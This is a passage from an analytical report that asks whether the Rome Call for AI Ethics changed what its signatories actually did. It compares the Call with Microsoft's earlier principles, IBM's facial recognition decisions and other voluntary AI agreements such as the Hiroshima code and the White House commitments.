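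Salesforce, a business software company, signed the Call on 27 October 2025. Sabastian Niles, its president and chief legal officer, said signing meant "deepening Salesforce's commitment" to trusted and ethical AI at every stage of development and use. He also cited Agentforce, the company's AI agent product, as a trusted innovation. Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor at the Academy, said the task was to translate ethics into practice, according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025).

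"Deepening" at least implies change, but Niles did not say what would change or by when. Neither company's statement is specific enough for an outsider to show a year later that the company had failed to keep it. Both statements are consistent with the companies already considering themselves compliant, so the signatures alone are weak evidence that the Call changed their plans.

The chip designer Qualcomm had also signed by October 2025, when the Academy listed it with Microsoft, IBM and Cisco as examples of earlier signatories. The list was not exhaustive, but it did not include Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, which develop some of the best-known AI models. The Academy would almost certainly have named any of them that had signed, so it is unlikely that any had by then, although one could have signed since.

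Their absence would limit the Call's influence on the companies whose decisions matter most for advanced AI. But an AI company can evidently have a relationship with the Vatican without going through the Call. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the encyclical's presentation in May 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) pictured him there with Leo.

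### The principles Microsoft already had

Microsoft published six AI principles in the book *The Future Computed* in January 2018, and they match the Call's six principles one for one. Brad Smith, who later signed the Call for Microsoft, co-wrote the book's foreword.

| Rome Call, 2020 | Microsoft, 2018 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency: systems must in principle be explainable | Transparency: systems should be understandable | The Call has the qualifier "in principle" |
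| Inclusion: everyone's needs count, so that everyone can benefit | Inclusiveness: systems should empower everyone | The Call puts more stress on human needs |
| Responsibility: designers and deployers must act responsibly | Accountability: people should answer for AI systems | The Call also asks them to be transparent |
| Impartiality: no creating bias or acting on it | Fairness: systems should treat people fairly | The Call adds human dignity |
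| Reliability: systems must work reliably | Reliability and safety: systems should work reliably and safely | Microsoft adds safety |
| Security and privacy | Privacy and security | The order |

Microsoft published its principles two years before the Call, so the Call cannot have influenced them. They quite plausibly influenced the Call, because Microsoft hosted the Academy's representatives and commented on their draft. The RenAIssance Foundation later brought the Call's wording closer to Microsoft's by replacing "responsibility" with "accountability" and asking for systems that are "understandable".

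The Call and Microsoft's principles could also both have drawn on ideas that were already common. Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Anyone writing six principles at the time would probably have included most of these. But other drafters grouped these ideas differently. In 2019 the OECD adopted five principles and the EU's expert group proposed seven requirements, and neither list matches the Call as closely as Microsoft's does.

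Some borrowing from Microsoft therefore seems more likely than not, though only the Academy's drafts could confirm it. The Call's one example of a technology that needs regulation, facial recognition, also suggests borrowing, because Smith had publicly asked governments to regulate it in July 2018. The Academy's own contribution is easier to see in the passages on education, the planet and vulnerable people.

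IBM also dates its Principles for Trust and Transparency to 2018. Microsoft and IBM could both sign the Call without abandoning anything they had already published. If a government later adopts the same six principles, it may have taken them from Microsoft or from AI ethics principles already in common use, rather than from the Vatican.

### A study that finds more influence

*The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Pakpahan and Ermansyah, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It applies the "norm life cycle", a theory that the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out in 1998. In the first stage, "norm entrepreneurs" promote a new standard of behaviour. The standard then spreads among states and organisations in a "cascade". In the last stage, internalisation, it becomes part of ordinary policy and practice.

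The two researchers found evidence of all three stages in public documents and academic literature. They identified the Academy, Microsoft, IBM, the FAO and the philosopher Luciano Floridi as early promoters. As evidence of the cascade, they cited the UN, the OECD and the European Union, and activities such as a side event at the UN General Assembly in 2020. Their main examples of internalisation were Italy's AI policies, the EU's AI Act and Japan's Society 5.0, a government vision of a society that balances technological progress with human needs.

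The dates seriously undermine parts of this account. The study cites a 2019 OECD report as evidence that the OECD had built the Call's principles into its recommendations, but the Call did not exist until 2020. Japan's government introduced Society 5.0 in 2016. The AI Act came later, but the Commission was planning AI rules before the signing, and the EU expert group had already included fairness in its requirements in 2019.

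Italy is the most plausible example of the Call's influence, because its innovation minister signed the Call and its prime minister later promoted it. Pakpahan and Ermansyah report that Italian guidelines ask companies to align their products with the Call's ethical principles, and that the policy promotes independent audits. They do not quote a passage from the Italian strategy that names the Call, and an Italian ministry could just as easily have adopted principles such as transparency and inclusion from the EU as from the Vatican.

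The study also seems to treat the Call and AI ethics in general as one norm. Finnemore and Sikkink thought a cascade rarely begins before about a third of states have adopted a norm. Principles like transparency may well have passed that point, since dozens of governments back the OECD and UNESCO texts. But only one government minister signed the Call at its launch, so its spread among states has been very small.

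The evidence for internalisation inside companies is even weaker. It consists of workshops, training and technology development reported by the RenAIssance Foundation, which exists to promote the Call. Training can change how people work, but internalisation would show in routine practice, such as engineers checking for bias without being reminded or managers delaying a product because it fails a test. Public documents rarely record such things, and the two researchers acknowledge that their method misses confidential material and internal dynamics. They also call it unrealistic to expect voluntary adoption of norms like the Call's without strict regulation, which fits poorly with the idea that companies have already internalised them.

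## What signatories have done, and how other voluntary agreements compare

### IBM and facial recognition

IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition looks at first like the clearest case of a signatory changing its conduct because of the Rome Call. On 8 June 2020, just over three months after the signing, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Facial recognition is the only technology that the Call singles out for regulation. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called the withdrawal the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory use of facial recognition.

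But Krishna gave other reasons. In the letter (IBM, 2020), he referred to a police officer's killing of George Floyd two weeks earlier and opposed using the technology for racial profiling and mass surveillance. The only ethical principles he cited were IBM's own, from 2018. He did not mention the Call, although it would have been easy to cite in a letter asking Congress for responsible technology policies.

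IBM may also have had less to lose than its rivals. According to Consumer Reports, researchers had found that its software misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women almost 35 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. The company also did not leave the business completely. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business* cites an Axios report that IBM would keep supporting existing clients.

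Amazon, which had not signed the Call, suspended police use of its facial recognition software for a year two days after Krishna's letter. Microsoft, which had signed, said the next day that it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law. Signatories and a non-signatory took similar steps in the same week, so the protests over Floyd's death explain the timing much better than the Call does.

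IBM also has an AI Ethics Board, which governs its internal processes, guidelines and risk assessments for AI. In a 2024 article reaffirming its support for the Call, IBM described the board and its 2018 principles but did not credit the Call with either. The article does not give the date the board was created, so timing cannot show whether the Call influenced it.

IBM organised a two-day university summit on the Call with the Pontifical Academy for Life and the University of Notre Dame, according to Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The Call's influence is easier to see here, since the event carried its name and is unlikely to have taken place in that form without it. But the summit was not a change in how IBM builds or sells AI.

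### Microsoft

Microsoft's main internal rulebook for AI is its Responsible AI Standard, which sets out what product teams must do before they release a system, such as assessing its likely impact on people. The company introduced the first version internally in autumn 2019, a few months before the Call. The second version, published in June 2022, is organised around Microsoft's own six principles. Because those principles match the Call's, a team that follows the standard also follows much of the Call, but the Call is not needed to explain why the standard exists.

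With the 2022 version, Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for access to its facial recognition services and withdrew tools that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces. These limits came after the Call, but Microsoft was already moving in this direction when it published principles for facial recognition in December 2018.

In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The layoffs were part of 10,000 job cuts, and Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI. Signatories of the Call promise ethics by design, which is roughly what the team worked on. It is impossible to say whether the cut broke Microsoft's promise, because the Call does not specify any staff or procedures that a signatory has to keep.

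Microsoft has published an annual transparency report on responsible AI since 2024. The Call lacks this kind of follow-up, and Microsoft had promised the report in its 2023 commitments to the White House. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, from September 2026, also has closer precedents than the Call. Anthropic published a constitution for its models in 2023, and OpenAI published a specification of how its models should behave in 2024.

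### The FAO and Italy

The Food and Agriculture Organization has supported the Call warmly but in general terms. On the first anniversary of the signing, FAO director-general Qu Dongyu said that the organisation used "ethical AI" in its work and was "fully committed" to the Call (FAO (2021)). He did not name a policy or project that the organisation had changed. In 2022 the UN system adopted shared principles for its use of AI, based on UNESCO's Recommendation, and these are a more obvious source of rules for the FAO's own use of AI than the Call.

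Italy's AI law took effect in October 2025, more than five years after the country's innovation minister signed the Call. The law promotes transparent, responsible and human-centred use of AI, which is consistent with the Call but also with almost every other set of AI principles. Its drafters required its provisions to follow the EU's AI Act and did not tie the law to the Call. The national AI strategy, which a government committee is still updating, offers no better evidence of the Call's influence so far.

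Meloni promised to draw the other G7 leaders' attention to the Call, but during Italy's G7 presidency her government put its practical effort into the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists adoption of the Hiroshima code of conduct among Italy's priorities. During the presidency, a G7 working group also asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring how companies applied the code, while nobody seems to have asked for anything similar for the Call.

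### The missing audit

No one appears to have independently audited any signatory's compliance with the Call, and doing so would be difficult. For example, the Call requires AI systems to be explainable "in principle", which would exclude almost nothing, and a company could meet the principle of inclusion by pointing to a single product for disabled users.

Companies' own reports cannot fill this gap. A company chooses which projects to describe and can leave out a product that failed a bias test. It also has little reason to separate what it did because of the Call from what it would have done anyway. Even an honest report from Microsoft would mostly describe how well the company follows its own standard.

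Around the time of the signing, Microsoft said that advice from its AI ethics committee had led it to cut off "significant sales". The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) cited this as an example of how little transparency such programmes offered. Microsoft's claim may well be true, but outsiders would need to know which sales the company had refused, and why, to learn anything from it.

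### Is the Call ethics washing?

The Next Web raised the charge of ethics washing three days after the signing. Its article pointed out that Microsoft already had similar principles, that the Call proposed no specific restrictions even on facial recognition, and that technology companies had begun to see new rules as inevitable and wanted to shape them. Critics had already made the same charge against the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, whose drafters had left out the language of "red lines", according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019).

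The charge combines two claims. The first, that companies improved their reputations without changing their conduct, has fairly strong evidence behind it. Microsoft and IBM joined the Vatican in endorsing principles much like those they already had, and none of their later decisions on AI products clearly traces back to the signing. This does not show that they acted cynically, since a company that sincerely believes in its principles would also willingly endorse them again.

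The other claim is that such pledges delay or weaken regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, reported in 2023 that Microsoft and Google had pressed EU legislators to place duties on the companies that deploy general-purpose AI rather than on those that build it. This is probably the strongest evidence against Microsoft, which had endorsed a call for new regulation three years earlier. But a company can support regulation in general without supporting every rule, and Google, which had not signed the Call, lobbied in the same way. Nobody has shown that a legislator softened a rule because of the Call.

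Defenders reply that the Call was never meant to work like a regulation. Archbishop Paglia wanted to develop a common language. Brad Smith said in 2021 that the Call would help promote a "thoughtful, respectful and inclusive conversation" about AI and society (FAO). Dario Gil, IBM's research director, made a similar case at the Vatican in January 2023, saying that there was no "grand solution" and that "we need all the help we can get", according to *North Star*, a Catholic report of the event (USCCB).

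The Call did start conversations, some of them between people who rarely meet, and this is a reasonable answer to anyone who faults it for not being a law. It is a weaker answer to complaints about signatories' conduct, because the Call's promoters have claimed more than a conversation. The RenAIssance Foundation says that signatories commit to "follow and comply with" the principles, and Smith spoke of honouring them. A company that takes credit for this commitment can't reasonably describe it as a discussion when asked about compliance.

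Companies have not made much progress toward the Call's goal of a shared language either. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that they disclose AI risks in different formats and vocabularies. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Most of these companies never signed the Call, so the findings are weak evidence about the Call itself, but they do show that large companies don't yet share a common language for AI risks.

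Agreeing on terms also doesn't settle how to apply them. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) describes the Rome Call as a fundamental initiative but says its principles are hard to turn into methods for designing AI systems. Two engineers who agree on the word "impartiality" can still disagree about whether a hiring tool should produce equal selection rates or equal error rates for men and women.

Climate reporting is the best precedent for the Call's defenders. Saeri and colleagues describe how companies first disclosed their emissions inconsistently, until a 2017 framework gave them a common vocabulary and governments later made such reporting mandatory. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers. A voluntary vocabulary can therefore eventually lead to changes in conduct. But the climate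 framework specified what companies should report, and the cuts followed a legal requirement. The Call has no reporting specifications and no legal requirement behind it.

### Six voluntary agreements

Other voluntary agreements on AI differ most in who has to report and whether anyone checks.

| Agreement | Who takes part | What they promise | Who reports | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Call (2020) | Companies, universities, religious leaders and others | Six principles | Endorsing organisations, with no deadline | Nobody |
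| OECD AI Principles (2019) | More than 40 governments and the EU | Five principles and five policy recommendations | Governments, on their national policies | The OECD reviews progress but does not audit companies |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | UNESCO's member states | Shared values and action in 11 policy areas | Governments, periodically | UNESCO helps countries assess their readiness |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Organisations that choose to report | Eleven actions on risk, security and transparency | Each organisation, through an OECD questionnaire | Nobody verifies the answers; the OECD publishes and analyses them |
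| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies | Eight commitments on safety, security and trust | Companies, on their models' abilities and limits | No official body; academics have scored public evidence |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | Internal teams and auditors, to a board committee | Auditors whom the companies hire |

The OECD and UNESCO texts are hard to compare directly with the Call because governments adopt them. A government can turn a principle into law or a public purchasing rule, which a signatory of the Call such as Microsoft cannot do. The other three agreements are closer comparisons because companies make the promises.

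### The Hiroshima reports

Under the Hiroshima code, developers of advanced AI should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, protect it against theft and attack, and disclose what it can and can't do. The code is more detailed than the Call but still leaves many details undefined. Rapson (2024) observed in *The G7's Response to AI Governance* that it suggests security controls without specifying them, and considered transparency reporting and content authentication its most concrete parts.

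The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. It analysed reports from 20 organisations that year and now counts 25 in the first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. OECD (2025) named Microsoft and Salesforce among the organisations that reported. Microsoft thus answered standard questions about its AI practices under this voluntary scheme five years after signing the Rome Call, which has no such questions. The lack of comparable reports on the Call is probably due more to its design than to companies refusing to report.

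The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that larger firms were trying out watermarks and other tools for showing where content came from, but that adoption remained limited. Some participants said that preparing a report had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. A voluntary scheme could plausibly change a company in this way, because someone has to find out who is responsible for a risk before reporting it.

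It is much harder to tell from the reports which companies behave well. Saeri and colleagues call the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". The OECD acknowledges that the reports are sometimes difficult to compare, and participants strongly objected to any ranking, which they thought could penalise honesty. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness might rank below one that hides it. But without some comparison, customers and regulators can't use the reports to reward better conduct.

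The OECD has since released a second version of the framework, which also invites companies that only use or supply AI systems to report. By the launch, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to IT-Online. The OECD will use reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best measurement of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. The paper divides the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the initial scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

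The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed a year later than most of the others. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief could copy to run it. Eleven companies scored zero there, and the average was 17 percent. (The study also gives 22.9 percent in its results, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.)

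A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because a company may protect its model weights well and have good reasons not to publish how. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them received the points automatically because they had no models that produced either.

Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. Microsoft's failure to earn it is consistent with concern about its 2023 layoffs, but the indicator covers more than one team and measures what the company had documented.

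The scores also do not show that the commitments changed companies' conduct. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that, soon after signing, companies report what they have changed, so that outsiders can distinguish new conduct from old.

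The researchers could do this because at least some of the commitments specified an action. They still found several too vague to judge with confidence, including a promise to advance privacy. Most of the Call's principles are about as vague as that promise.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further in this respect. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

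In December the six companies added deadlines to the Accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have until 31 December to hire an auditor and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. In January, anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and who it is. But the Accord is voluntary, the companies choose their own auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for their work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the Accord, so it is also open to the suspicion critics had of the Call, that companies had written the standards they would be judged by.

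None of these results measures the Call's effect. Microsoft scored 73 percent on the 2023 commitments and IBM scored 53 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored higher than both, and none of the three was among the signatories the Academy named in 2025. The sample includes only two early signatories, so a comparison would show very little even if they had ranked first and second. The indicators also cover matters the Call barely addresses, such as theft of model weights.

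A fair test of the Call would need indicators taken from its text. To measure inclusion, for example, a researcher could check whether a company publishes its systems' error rates for different languages and for people with disabilities. The researcher would need the same information from before February 2020 and from similar companies that never signed. If signatories had improved more than non-signatories, the Call would be one possible reason, although companies already planning to improve might also have been the most willing to sign.
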